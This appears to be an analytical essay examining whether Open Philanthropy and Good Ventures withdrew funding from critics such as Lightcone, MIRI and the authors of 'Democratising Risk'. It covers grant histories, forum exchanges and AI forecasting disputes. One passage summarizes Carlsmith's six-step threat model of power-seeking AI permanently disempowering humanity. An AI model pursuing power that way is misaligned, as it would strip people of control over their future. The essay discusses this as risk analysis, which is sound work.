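In 2023, about 40 survey respondents named LessWrong among the four things that had helped them most, not counting the writing of its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. About 15 named Lightcone's other work, and about 125 named 80,000 Hours. Rose warned that the surveys would miss most of the harm a program did, because people it had put off were unlikely to be surveyed.

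SPARC, a summer program that lost its funding in the same exits as Lightcone, looked like the best value of the five in the 2020 figures, partly because volunteers did much of the work and the estimate didn't count their time. LessWrong came second and also lost its funding. A poor rating from Open Philanthropy's staff is therefore an unlikely explanation for either loss. Criticism can't explain SPARC's, because SPARC was not known for criticizing the funder.

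### The exchange with Moskovitz

Much of the debate under the June 2024 announcement was between Habryka and Moskovitz. They disagreed about whether Good Ventures had chosen what to stop funding by subject or by association, what the money had achieved, and what Moskovitz was responsible for.

Habryka thought the unusual projects had paid for themselves by attracting other donors. He named Tallinn, Jed McCaleb and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and predicted that dropping these projects would drive such people away. Moskovitz found this "pretty counterintuitive". He suspected that a less peculiar movement would have attracted many more donors, and believed that his own role as the dominant funder was part of the problem. Buterin and McCaleb had each given Lightcone $1 million in 2023, which is some evidence for Habryka's view, but doesn't show how many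 other donors saw the same projects and decided not to give.

He also blamed Open Philanthropy for part of the damage from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022 and whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major donor to effective altruism. Habryka said Open Philanthropy could have made the collapse less likely or handled the aftermath better. He added that the people who had done the most for the movement's reputation afterward were the ones now losing money.

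Moskovitz thought the rationality community should find donors who sincerely shared its norms, which he had come to see as "a kind of purity test". He wrote that he couldn't decide what norms effective altruists adopted, "but I can control whether I fuel it". Habryka answered that he wanted a funder to judge Lightcone by its effect on AI risk, which he and Moskovitz both cared about, and that he wanted no special freedom in how he spent money.

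Moskovitz then suggested that Habryka might treat the episode as evidence of how his ideas came across to people whose support he wanted. Instead, Moskovitz wrote, Habryka seemed to have concluded that "it is the constituents who are wrong!" Habryka agreed that he should change his mind somewhat, but added, as context, that he considered the combined portfolio of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures "quite bad for the world", and worse since the exits. He expected most readers to disagree. He said Moskovitz was clearly smart, cared about the same things, and was "causing pretty huge harm".

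Habryka didn't defend this claim in the thread. When a commenter asked why the grants were harmful and not just worse than they could be, another person linked to something Habryka had recently written on LessWrong. The closest he came to an argument was a general remark that an organization can get many things right, but the few it gets wrong can "flip the sign" of everything it does. He felt the same about many people at the AI company Anthropic.

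Moskovitz made his remark about a chilling effect in a different part of the discussion. He had joked, "I can confirm that Oliver dislikes us especially", and Habryka had replied that this was roughly fair, though he respected many people at Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz then asked him to distinguish the organization from its staff. He wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had lost a job over the exits, so many of the staff presumably agreed with Habryka and still wanted to work with him. Moskovitz didn't work in their office and trusted Habryka's sense of what they felt more than his own, so he accepted that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He wrote that he hadn't intended this and would try to reduce it. Habryka thanked him and offered to report any chilling effects he noticed in later months.

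People who repeat the remark often rely on it for more than Moskovitz said. He was talking about Open Philanthropy's own staff, and he was taking Habryka's word for how they felt. He conceded that his funding choices had made people around him more cautious than he wanted. That caution could easily spread to grantees, who depend on those same staff to argue for them. But he didn't say that grantees were afraid to criticize him or had reason to be, and he didn't admit to punishing anyone.

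The two men ended on fairly good terms. Moskovitz wrote that he had never expected to live up to Habryka's values and was "only trying to get back into integrity with my own". He hoped Habryka would keep talking to people at Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz later deleted his forum account, so his comments in the conversation now appear under an anonymous label.

### Habryka's list and the funder's replies

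In the following months Habryka made a broader accusation on LessWrong, writing that he could hardly think of an organization he had ever been excited about that Open Philanthropy would still fund. His examples included Lightcone, MIRI, CFAR, SPARC and FABRIC, the group behind the European camps. He guessed, with less confidence, that Redwood Research would be turned down if it applied. He thought a grantee now had to avoid controversy, avoid anyone Moskovitz disliked and show no sign of turning politically against Open Philanthropy. He expected that nobody would state these conditions, and that a group that didn't take the hint would get less money each time.

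That is the closest he came to accusing the funder of retaliation, and he based it on conversations and a pattern he saw, not on a case of someone losing a grant after speaking up. Some of the list now looks wrong. Redwood later got one of the funder's large grants, and FABRIC received more money that November, though it may have been an exit payment. SPARC, however, had already received its last grant.

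A reader reposted the comment that autumn in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, where someone answered its claim about right-of-center policy work with only "This is false." Habryka called the answer "weirdly aggressive, authoritative and contextless". He said he had explained his reasons at length and that nobody could do anything with a flat denial from someone senior. Another reader thought the reply was useless for settling the question and offered only an authority's reassurance. A third had marked it as helpful to thank the person for saying anything, because leaders of organizations find it hard to discuss such things in detail.

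That November, Luke Muehlhauser confirmed on behalf of Open Philanthropy that it had a restriction on right-of-center work, though a narrower one than Habryka had described. He also cautioned against reading much into a refusal, because Open Philanthropy turns down most of what it sees, for many reasons, and the fact of a refusal "says nothing about why". That is a fair warning to anyone who takes a single rejection as punishment, but it applies less to Lightcone, because the staff never got to decide on its renewal.

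### The podcast

Habryka made his case at greatest length in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a podcast episode that Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton released in April 2025. He said the change came some time between mid-2023 and early 2024, when Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation. According to Habryka, Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions, so they would propose a good project only if its low risk to Moskovitz's reputation was obvious at a glance.

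If that is right, few of the losses would show up as refused recommendations. But whether it is right depends on what staff and donors said to each other in private, and Habryka was not there. His dates also don't establish whether the donor's worries had begun while Lightcone's 2023 application was under review. When he first described that decision, though, he blamed the grantmakers' low opinion of the work and didn't mention Moskovitz's reputation.

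The hosts warned listeners that the episode was one-sided, which they and Habryka regretted. They had invited Open Philanthropy to record its own episode, but it declined and sent a written response, which the hosts read out at the end and linked from the episode's page.

In the LessWrong comments on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, Habryka denied having said that Open Philanthropy would choose well if Good Ventures left it alone, as some listeners had understood him. He thought Open Philanthropy did harm on balance even without the donors' limits, though he was much less sure of that. He thought an Open Philanthropy still run by Karnofsky would probably have been good for the world. So he objected to Open Philanthropy's own judgment as well as the donors' restrictions.

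### What outsiders made of it

Several people thought Habryka was being unfair to Moskovitz. One LessWrong commenter collected Moskovitz's statements about energy, stress and moral responsibility, and argued that reducing them to a concern for reputation lost "important nuance", mostly in a way that made Moskovitz look bad. Someone replied that Moskovitz had confirmed the broad outline and was only uncomfortable with what followed from it.

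Yarrow Bouchard made a sharper complaint in a comment on Telleen-Lawton's *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (2025), the Effective Altruism Forum version of the episode's page. Bouchard thought Habryka habitually turned moral disagreements into arguments about other people's motives. In Bouchard's reading, Moskovitz objected to what he saw as tolerance of racism among rationalists and did not want to fund it, and his reputation was a secondary concern. This is a guess, since Bouchard admitted to knowing very little of the background and Moskovitz never put it in those terms. It does fit Moskovitz's remark about discovering that he had paid for a platform for someone he loathed. If Bouchard is right, Moskovitz's exit was a matter of conscience, and he could have left even if Habryka had never criticized him.

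Others thought the complaints were hurting Habryka's cause. A reader of the podcast's transcript called it self-indulgent and said it explained well enough why the funders had lost interest in Lightcone. In the June 2024 discussion, one person found him arrogant for describing the dropped projects as the heart of the community, when many people worked in areas that kept their funding. Another asked critics to be gentler with a donor who was spending hours answering them.

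Commenters also criticized Open Philanthropy. One suspected that its talk of limited capacity was "a euphemism" for not believing in the work. Another felt that it had once tried hard to be frank but now seemed to write carefully defensible statements that contained only true things. That commenter exempted Moskovitz, whose comments seemed straightforward. After the podcast, a LessWrong reader drew a comparison to venture capital, arguing that investors who can't judge unusual projects hire experts to do it and then keep the experts whose choices please them. If this happened at Open Philanthropy, unusual grantees would lose out even though nobody wished them harm.

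Rufus Pollock, who was outside the movement and interested in how it had gained influence so quickly, examined the late-2024 fundraiser in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*. Pollock was first struck by the amount of money. Lightcone had been getting more than $7 million a year, and over $8 million of its donations in the years covered had come through Open Philanthropy. Pollock accepted Habryka's explanation that the money had stopped because of the risk to Moskovitz's reputation, and guessed that the collapse of FTX was behind it. The fundraiser was much more explicit than Good Ventures' own announcement, which Pollock dismissed as "classic PR speak". According to the passage Pollock quotes, Good Ventures would not fund a group that did almost any "rationality community building", even if it was a small part of the group's work and there were other good reasons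 to fund it.

Pollock's account is a useful check because Pollock had no stake in the quarrel, but nearly all of it comes from Lightcone's own post, so it is not independent evidence about the motive. It also describes Lightcone's other financial problems. The FTX Future Fund, another of Lightcone's three largest donors, had disappeared. Lightcone returned around half of what the fund had given it and spent another 15% on legal fees.

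### Lightcone's money since the exits

Lightcone's annual spending fell from about $8 million to about $3 million. Besides the two gifts of $1 million, it received $100,000 from the writer Scott Alexander in 2023. In 2025 it needed $3.1 million in donations and raised almost exactly that amount. About $400,000 covered Lighthaven's losses, $1.7 million paid for LessWrong and other work, and $1 million went to a mortgage payment left over from 2024.

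The SFF has remained Lightcone's main institutional supporter, but about half the people who recommend the SFF's grants have to recuse themselves from decisions on Lightcone because they are friends with its staff. Tallinn also helped pay for Lightcone's settlement with FTX's bankruptcy estate, on the understanding that he would withhold half of what the SFF later recommended for Lightcone until the amount withheld reached $1.29 million.

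In December 2025, Lightcone asked for $2 million to get through the next year and hoped for $3 million. It expected to close if it raised less than $1.4 million and had no firm promises of more. By mid-2026, *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155, just above that threshold, though the total may not include gifts made in other ways. Habryka wrote in the December appeal that Coefficient Giving still seemed to have "some kind of blacklist" against recommending grants to Lightcone, and he expected no money from it in 2026.

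### Did the criticism cost Lightcone its funding?

Habryka made his harshest remarks in response to the exits, so they can't have caused the decision. Only his earlier remarks could have, and Moskovitz's joke suggests that he already knew Habryka disliked how he gave money away.

Moskovitz's stated reason was that he no longer wanted to answer for the rationality community. He applied it to a set of groups, including some that had not attacked him. Habryka mostly accepts a version of this. In the December 2025 appeal, he blamed the loss of Lightcone's former funders on "political or institutional constraints", not a grudge over anything he had said. When a critic's own explanation leaves out retaliation, others should have some positive evidence before alleging it.

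SPARC's loss of funding makes Lightcone's less surprising. By the rough estimate based on SPARC, someone who thought retaliation was 20% likely should raise that to at most 27% after Lightcone's loss. The losses of other critics in the same community, such as MIRI, don't raise it much further, because Good Ventures dropped these groups in one broad decision and their losses count as a single piece of evidence.

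The criticism could still have had an effect after 2024. By the time Good Ventures reopened some areas in October 2025, it had heard Habryka call its giving harmful and had seen a podcast devoted to its failings. A donor might well hesitate to fund such a critic again, and a program officer might hesitate to suggest it. But Good Ventures didn't announce a return to wild animal welfare either, where no one had attacked it in a comparable way. Moskovitz also had the same objections to the rationality community as before, and could have left Lightcone out because of those alone. Habryka's continued criticism would have given him one more reason not to reconsider.

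## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Eliezer Yudkowsky

MIRI, another of the rationality groups that Good Ventures reportedly dropped in 2024, had publicly disagreed with the funder for much longer than Lightcone had. Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Open Philanthropy recommended about $14.8 million for it between 2016 and 2020, and no later grant is on record. In December 2025, Yudkowsky wrote that badly mistaken beliefs about AI had controlled the funder's money. In early 2026, Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million.

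### Karnofsky's 2012 critique

The first public criticism came from the funder's side. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who later led Open Philanthropy, wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" but that he didn't consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. He explained why in a long LessWrong post in May 2012.

Karnofsky objected that the institute neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". His example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but has no goal of its own. It displays a route, and the driver decides whether to take it. If very advanced AI could work the same way, much of the danger the institute described might never arise. Yudkowsky replied that a planner powerful enough to matter would still need some standard for choosing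 which plans to show, and that people couldn't check plans much cleverer than their own. Karnofsky also thought the institute's picture of disaster depended on many separate assumptions, and that the organization had little to show for its years of work.

Yudkowsky thanked Karnofsky for the "rare gift" of a detailed and well-meant critique. The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, agreed with many of the objections, especially those about the organization's past competence. Muehlhauser later joined Open Philanthropy. When Open Philanthropy first considered a grant to MIRI, its leader, Karnofsky, was already one of MIRI's best-known critics, and both sides had been open about their views of each other.

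### The grants of 2016 to 2020

| Award | Amount | Period | Basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Staff wanted to show that they valued MIRI without fully endorsing it |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | An excellent outside review of one result |
| Undated | $150,000 | – | A small discretionary grant to help programmers move into AI safety |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | The combined judgments of a committee |
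| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | The same committee |

The first award was the largest grant MIRI (2016) had ever received, but Open Philanthropy wrote that it was making the grant "despite our strong reservations" about the research. Its staff had found MIRI's work so hard to judge that they set up a special review of five recent results. MIRI chose the results, all from its agent foundations program. Four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, and eight outside academics divided the written papers among them. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the program as a whole.

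The staff concluded that MIRI had made fairly little progress and, more tentatively, that its program had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other research they might fund. They compared the combined output to one to three years' work by "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student". MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed without time for much more discussion, whether or not the research was going well.

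Because of these doubts, Open Philanthropy's staff decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. They still recommended $500,000, for several reasons. They said they might be wrong about the research and that few people were qualified to correct them. MIRI had described the problem of giving an AI the right goals when hardly anyone else was paying attention. Its staff had also put a lot of time into the review, and Open Philanthropy thought it owed them something for that.

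Another reason, which bears directly on what Yudkowsky later alleged, was that MIRI gave an unusually high probability to catastrophic accidents and was pessimistic about preventing them. The staff thought the field would benefit from having some people with that view, so in 2016 they counted MIRI's disagreement with them in its favor. They did complain that MIRI often communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways", but they were concerned that this put off mainstream AI researchers, not that it was rude to funders.

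Open Philanthropy's staff expected to renew the grant after a year but warned that they probably wouldn't keep doing so two or three years later without a stronger case for the research. The case improved sooner than they had expected. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Open Philanthropy's page for the 2017 grant, credits a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. The reviewer was an outstanding machine learning researcher, and the staff had previously found nobody of that standing who was so enthusiastic. Open Philanthropy had also made more AI grants by then, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. The staff remained skeptical overall but now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

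Staff let the Committee for Effective Altruism Support decide the size of the next two general grants by combining its members' judgments. Open Philanthropy's 2019 page, also titled *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and its 2020 page both describe the pros and cons as much the same as before. The 2020 grant was the largest MIRI had received. Combined with the remaining 2019 money, it provided $4.38 million a year, which MIRI (2020) estimated was roughly 60% of its expected budget.

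Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists a $6,243,750 share of the grant. The other $1.46 million was to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, through a partnership with Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy then decided not to go ahead with the partnership, but other funders supplied the money, so MIRI still received the full amount.

The five grants total $14,756,250. The EA Forum's count as of July 2022 was "over $14.7 million", which rules out another sizeable grant in the two years after the 2020 award. MIRI also handled $50,000 that November, but Good Ventures' *AI Impacts* shows that it passed the money on to a separate research project.

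### Cotra's forecast and the argument over it

By 2020, the two sides disagreed mainly about how soon powerful AI would arrive and how likely it was to end in disaster. That year Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a 169-page draft forecasting when "transformative AI" would arrive. She defined this as software with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution, which meant raising world economic growth from 2–3% a year to 20–30%.

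Her method had three steps. She first estimated how much computation it might take to train such a system, using biology as a guide. One comparison was with everything a human brain computes while growing up. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 30 years is about 10⁹ seconds, the total is:

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

At the other extreme, Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in the history of evolution performed around 10⁴¹ operations. Four other comparisons gave totals in between. She weighted the six by how plausible she found them, which produced a wide spread of possible requirements.

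She then forecast how much computation the best-funded developer could afford each year, as chips became cheaper, algorithms improved and budgets grew. The last step was to put the two together:

chance of transformative AI by a given year = share of the possible requirements that a developer could afford by that year

The answers were 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, as Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* summarized them.

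Yudkowsky attacked the report in a December 2021 essay that called biological comparisons "the trick that never works". He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs reveals almost nothing about how much the other needs. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar comparison decades earlier and expected human-level machines by about 2010. Yudkowsky thought that even a very large training run wouldn't produce a mind without the right methods, and that those methods might need far less computation than a brain. He also thought Cotra's dates were too late. He offered few dates of his own, though he had once, not entirely seriously, given the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030.

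Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the essay attacked assumptions the report explicitly did not make. He treated Cotra's method as one input among several, though the most important one that didn't rest on trusting other people's judgment. In *"Biological Anchors" Is About Bounding, Not Pinpointing, AI Timelines*, he agreed with most of the criticisms of the method but valued it for setting rough limits. He argued that if even the most demanding comparison would become affordable this century, it was hard to be confident that transformative AI was hundreds of years away.

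Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He thought Cotra had been right about the main point, that AI would improve as developers used more computation. He also thought most of those who challenged her assumptions had been wrong, but he no longer found a date in the 2050s plausible. His review therefore supports Yudkowsky more on the dates than on the method.

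Later forecasts for transformative AI may not have hurt MIRI's chances of a grant. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers agreed that agent foundations research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. MIRI's theoretical work needed time to become useful, so a funder who expected transformative AI in 2052 had more reason to support that work than one who expected it in 2030. Later forecasts would count against MIRI only once it wanted money to raise an alarm about AI.

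### Carlsmith's 5% and the objection to multiplying

Joe Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, took up the second question in a 2021 report on whether AI systems might seek power and take it from humanity. He divided the path to disaster by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans and acts strategically in the world | 65% | 65% |
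| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

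Yudkowsky calls this way of reasoning the Multiple Stage Fallacy. Almost any outcome can look unlikely if someone divides it into enough steps and gives each a moderate probability. His standard example is the election forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six hurdles Donald Trump had to clear to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance at each, which multiplies out to less than 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

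He thinks people make three mistakes when they do this. They are reluctant to give any step a probability of 95% or 99%, even when it deserves one. They don't account for what they would learn if the earlier steps succeeded. A candidate who has already cleared three hurdles is probably stronger than people thought, and so more likely to clear the fourth. They also overlook ways to reach the same result without one of the steps.

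Carlsmith's total would be 53% if every step had a probability of 90%, and doubling only the two 40% figures would raise it from 5% to about 21%. But someone who calls the method a fallacy still has to say which of the probabilities is too low. Carlsmith had made each one conditional on the earlier steps, as the method requires, so the remaining disagreement was mostly about how hard it is to make AI safe and whether people could contain a system that had gone wrong. In 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, which moved him closer to Yudkowsky's view.

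Yudkowsky's own view was still far from that. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence with today's methods will kill everyone. A funder who puts the risk at 5% or 10% can reasonably pay for safety research while companies keep building AI, but one who agrees with Yudkowsky would want to stop them.

### Yudkowsky's accusation of December 2025

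Yudkowsky (2025) posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* on the Effective Altruism Forum on December 20, 2025. He wrote that people kept asking him privately what he thought of effective altruism's record, and that he felt guilty for answering without giving its members a chance to object. He believed that Open Philanthropy, and effective altruists at Oxford in particular, had expected AI much too late and had put the risk of ruin much too low, and that these views had been "in control of funding".

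His evidence was his memory of conversations. He wrote that Open Philanthropy's staff had told him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports represented "the sort of worldview that controlled MIRI's chances of getting funding". By his account, if MIRI wanted a grant, it should expect staff to start from roughly those views and address its case to them. He didn't name the staff or date the conversations. The conversations presumably took place after the last large grant, because both reports appeared after February 2020.

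Yudkowsky is alleging a disagreement effect. By his account, MIRI would have faced the same difficulty even if it had never publicly criticized Open Philanthropy, because the staff would still have judged its plans by their own estimates. He doesn't claim that anyone held his 2021 essay against him. The advice he describes also sounds more like help than a threat, since the staff were telling an applicant how they would judge it.

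He was still harsh about the staff. He called the reliance on biological comparisons "facially absurd" and self-serving. He granted that Open Philanthropy's staff were earnest, but thought that keeping their beliefs free of what pleased their funders and friends was a hard problem and "frankly out of their league". He compared himself to a man on a sinking ship who is shouting at the passengers to get into the lifeboats when someone in a better suit announces a 10% chance that the ship will take on enough water to sink within a week.

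Anyone who wanted to change his mind had to show that, before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, people who expected AI sooner or thought the risk was higher had been able to direct substantial amounts of money, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. Evidence that it had tolerated dissenters or invited them to give talks was not enough.

The best-documented replies were about Oxford. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, recalled that in 2017 the philosopher Toby Ord's median estimate for human-level AI was only 15 years away. Ord then published figures from an exercise he had run that year with colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity's survival. Eight people had each drawn a curve showing when they expected human-level AI. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three people), 2035,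 2054 and 2079, which put the group's median at 2034. Ord thought these dates had held up well and that Yudkowsky was wrong about Oxford.

Ord's figures undercut the claim about Oxford's timelines but don't show who controlled grants. MacAskill's account is more relevant to that question. He had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast, and that some close advisers to its staff had thought it was 10 to 20 years away. But advisers don't necessarily decide where the money goes, and Ord's published estimate of the risk itself was 10%, at the edge of the range Yudkowsky considered too low.

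Owen Cotton-Barratt, another Oxford researcher, thought Yudkowsky overstated his case but was "directionally correct" about how the beliefs had differed. He disagreed about the purpose of the reports, which he had seen as honest attempts to work something out in public, where others could argue with them. It mattered less to him that they came from a large funder. Another commenter, titotal, objected that nobody could call the forecasts bad yet, because neither that kind of AI nor the ruin had arrived. Matthew Barnett pointed out that Cotra had forecast an economic explosion, a much higher bar than human-level AI, and that his own median for it was still around 2045.

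Muehlhauser's statements also bear on Yudkowsky's test. He has written that since 2010 his own reading of the arguments has been that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. He put less weight on this after considering other people's opinions. Still, the person in charge of AI governance grants held a view quite close to Yudkowsky's, though it isn't clear how much money he directed because of it before ChatGPT. Muehlhauser has also said that people who hold Yudkowsky's view should argue for it "loudly and repeatedly".

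Before ChatGPT's release, Open Philanthropy had recommended nearly $15 million for MIRI, the organization most closely identified with the dissenting view. The funding doesn't meet Yudkowsky's test, because the people who approved it didn't share that view. But it shows that in those years a group could disagree with the staff about nearly everything and still get more than half its budget on their recommendation.

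### Why the grants stopped

The 2020 grant was for two years, so MIRI would have needed a renewal around early 2022. Yudkowsky had published his criticism of Cotra's report a few weeks earlier, in December 2021. The timing alone could lead someone to suspect that the funder had punished him for it.

The suspicion depends on Open Philanthropy having refused MIRI funding, and there is no evidence that it did. Neither organization appears to have said whether MIRI applied again after 2020. Yudkowsky wrote that he had not engaged much with what he then considered "a lost cause", which suggests that MIRI may not have tried very hard to get more funding. If MIRI expected Open Philanthropy's staff to say no because of their views on AI, the disagreement could have ended the funding without a rejected proposal.

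MIRI also needed the money much less by then. In May 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave it 3,001 MKR tokens, which it sold for $15,592,829. Vitalik Buterin also made a surprise gift of ether worth $4,378,159. MIRI reported both gifts in *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). Together they came to almost $20 million, more than all of Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI combined.

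MIRI could spend only $2.5 million a year of the investor's money from 2021 to 2024, with the remaining $5.6 million or so available in 2025. The annual $2.5 million replaced a little over half of the $4.38 million a year that had come through Open Philanthropy. Together with the other support from 2020 and 2021, the investor's money was enough for MIRI to go six years without a public fundraiser (MIRI, 2025). MIRI's costs ranged from $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year between 2019 and 2024 and were lowest in 2022, after it had scaled back.

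Open Philanthropy takes a grantee's other funding into account. In 2016, its staff asked how much more money MIRI could use, and Soares answered that with two years of reserves and a budget of $3 million to $4 million, he would stop spending extra time on fundraising. MIRI's budget had grown by 2022, but a group with nearly $20 million in new gifts would still have been a less pressing case than one that was running short.

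The research had gone badly too. A MIRI employee, commenting on the 2025 fundraiser, said a large project from 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet at the time but had produced "(essentially) nothing". MIRI had also stopped publishing most of its research years earlier, for fear of helping others build dangerous AI. Open Philanthropy had asked in 2016 for a case that was stronger and easier to evaluate, but MIRI's secrecy made its case nearly impossible for outsiders to evaluate.

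Around 2022, MIRI largely gave up on solving the technical problem in time and turned to warning the public and policymakers. It now has a communications team and a governance team, which has drafted an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence. Open Philanthropy staff who had supported MIRI's mathematical research would have had to assess an almost entirely different organization. MIRI wrote in 2025 that it didn't know how many of its past funders would support the new work.

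Todd and Habryka both said that Good Ventures' 2024 exits covered MIRI, though Good Ventures never confirmed this by name. If they were right, a MIRI application after mid-2024 would probably have failed regardless of what Open Philanthropy's staff thought of it, for reasons that also applied to groups that had not publicly criticized Open Philanthropy, such as SPARC.

The lack of a renewal in 2022 is therefore weak evidence of retaliation. MIRI had plenty of money, a failed research project and a new purpose, so it might well have gone without another grant even if Yudkowsky had praised Cotra's report. The effect of disagreement that he describes is more believable, since he claims to have heard about it directly from staff, but his account is the only source for it.

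### Moskovitz's $10 million

MIRI's reserves had fallen to about $10 million by late 2025, against a target of $16 million, so it held a fundraiser that December with a goal of $6 million. Individual donors gave $1.8 million, and the SFF matched $1.6 million of that. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered another $2.9 million to complete the goal. Moskovitz's $10 million came "shortly after", according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), published on June 8. His donation was larger than any grant Open Philanthropy had recommended for MIRI. Together, the new gifts and the fundraiser roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

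MIRI thanked Moskovitz by name but did not mention Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures. It had prominently credited Open Philanthropy for the 2016 and 2020 grants, so the omission suggests but does not prove that this was a personal gift rather than a recommended grant. Someone at Coefficient Giving may still have given informal advice. Neither Moskovitz nor Coefficient Giving seems to have explained the gift publicly, and it drew surprisingly little comment from people who had argued for years about how the funder treated its critics.

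The gift is hard to reconcile with what Moskovitz said in 2024 about no longer supporting the rationality community's norms, since Yudkowsky did more than anyone to create that community. Moskovitz may have decided that MIRI's public campaign was separate from those norms, or that the danger from AI now outweighed his objections.

Some evidence supports the second guess. In November 2026, as Anthropic went public, Moskovitz told the *New York Times* that he and Tuna had invested in the company "to promote safety, not racing". He added that AI was moving too fast and that every leading developer should slow down. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces the statement on LessWrong. His position is milder than MIRI's demand for an international halt, but much closer to it than to the view that researchers have until the 2050s. He made the statement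 months after the gift and did not mention MIRI, so it can't establish why he gave.

The gift is still the best evidence in this case that Moskovitz doesn't punish people for criticizing the organization he funds. Very large gifts to any one group are rare, but their rarity alone doesn't weaken the inference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a donor who punished critics would have made this gift 1% of the time, and a donor who didn't would have made it 5% of the time. The first donor is a fifth as likely to make the gift, so the gift would lower a 20% suspicion that Moskovitz punishes critics to about 5%.

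The inference depends on Moskovitz having known about the criticism. He may never have read the December post, but he almost certainly knew that Yudkowsky thought Open Philanthropy had been wrong about AI, a view Yudkowsky had expressed publicly since at least 2021. Yudkowsky had criticized the staff's forecasts, not Moskovitz's motives or politics, so the gift is weaker evidence of how Moskovitz would treat someone who attacked him personally.

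The gift is even weaker evidence about the staff. If they had no part in it, it doesn't show whether they would recommend a grant to someone who had called their work absurd. It also doesn't disprove Yudkowsky's complaint. If Moskovitz gave the money because he had come to share more of MIRI's alarm, then MIRI regained funding when a donor's opinions moved toward its own, as we would expect if disagreement affects funding. Few other groups could count on reaching Moskovitz directly. MIRI had a bestselling book and a founder he had known of for years, while a small organization that disagrees with Coefficient Giving usually has to persuade a program officer first.

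## Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp's paper on existential risk research

In December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp released a paper criticizing how scholars study existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity or ruins its long-term future. They had heard warnings about funding before they published anything. Cremer then wrote that people in the field, many of them senior, had tried to stop the paper because they were afraid of offending funders, and she named Open Philanthropy as one of those funders. Neither Cremer nor Kemp has publicly reported losing funding since, whereas Lightcone and MIRI both stopped receiving money, for reasons that people later disputed.

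### The authors' institutes

*Democratising Risk* (2021) lists Cremer and Kemp's affiliations as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Only FHI seems to have relied on Open Philanthropy for funding. Within a week of the paper's release, Aaron Gertler, who had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism for three years, discussed the public grant records in a comment. He described a "consistent flow" of grants to FHI. CSER wasn't in Open Philanthropy's grants database, and he found no sign of funding for it after 2015. Gertler was about to start a job at Open Philanthropy, so he wasn't neutral, but anyone could check the database at the time.

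Nobody in the debate mentioned a grant to Cremer or Kemp personally. Cremer's institute could lose its Open Philanthropy funding, while Kemp's could only miss out on future grants.

### The argument

"Democratising Risk" mainly criticizes what Cremer and Kemp call the "techno-utopian approach", which they consider the oldest and most influential in the field. It combines three views. Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. Transhumanism favors using technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. Strong longtermism gives overriding importance to effects on the distant future.

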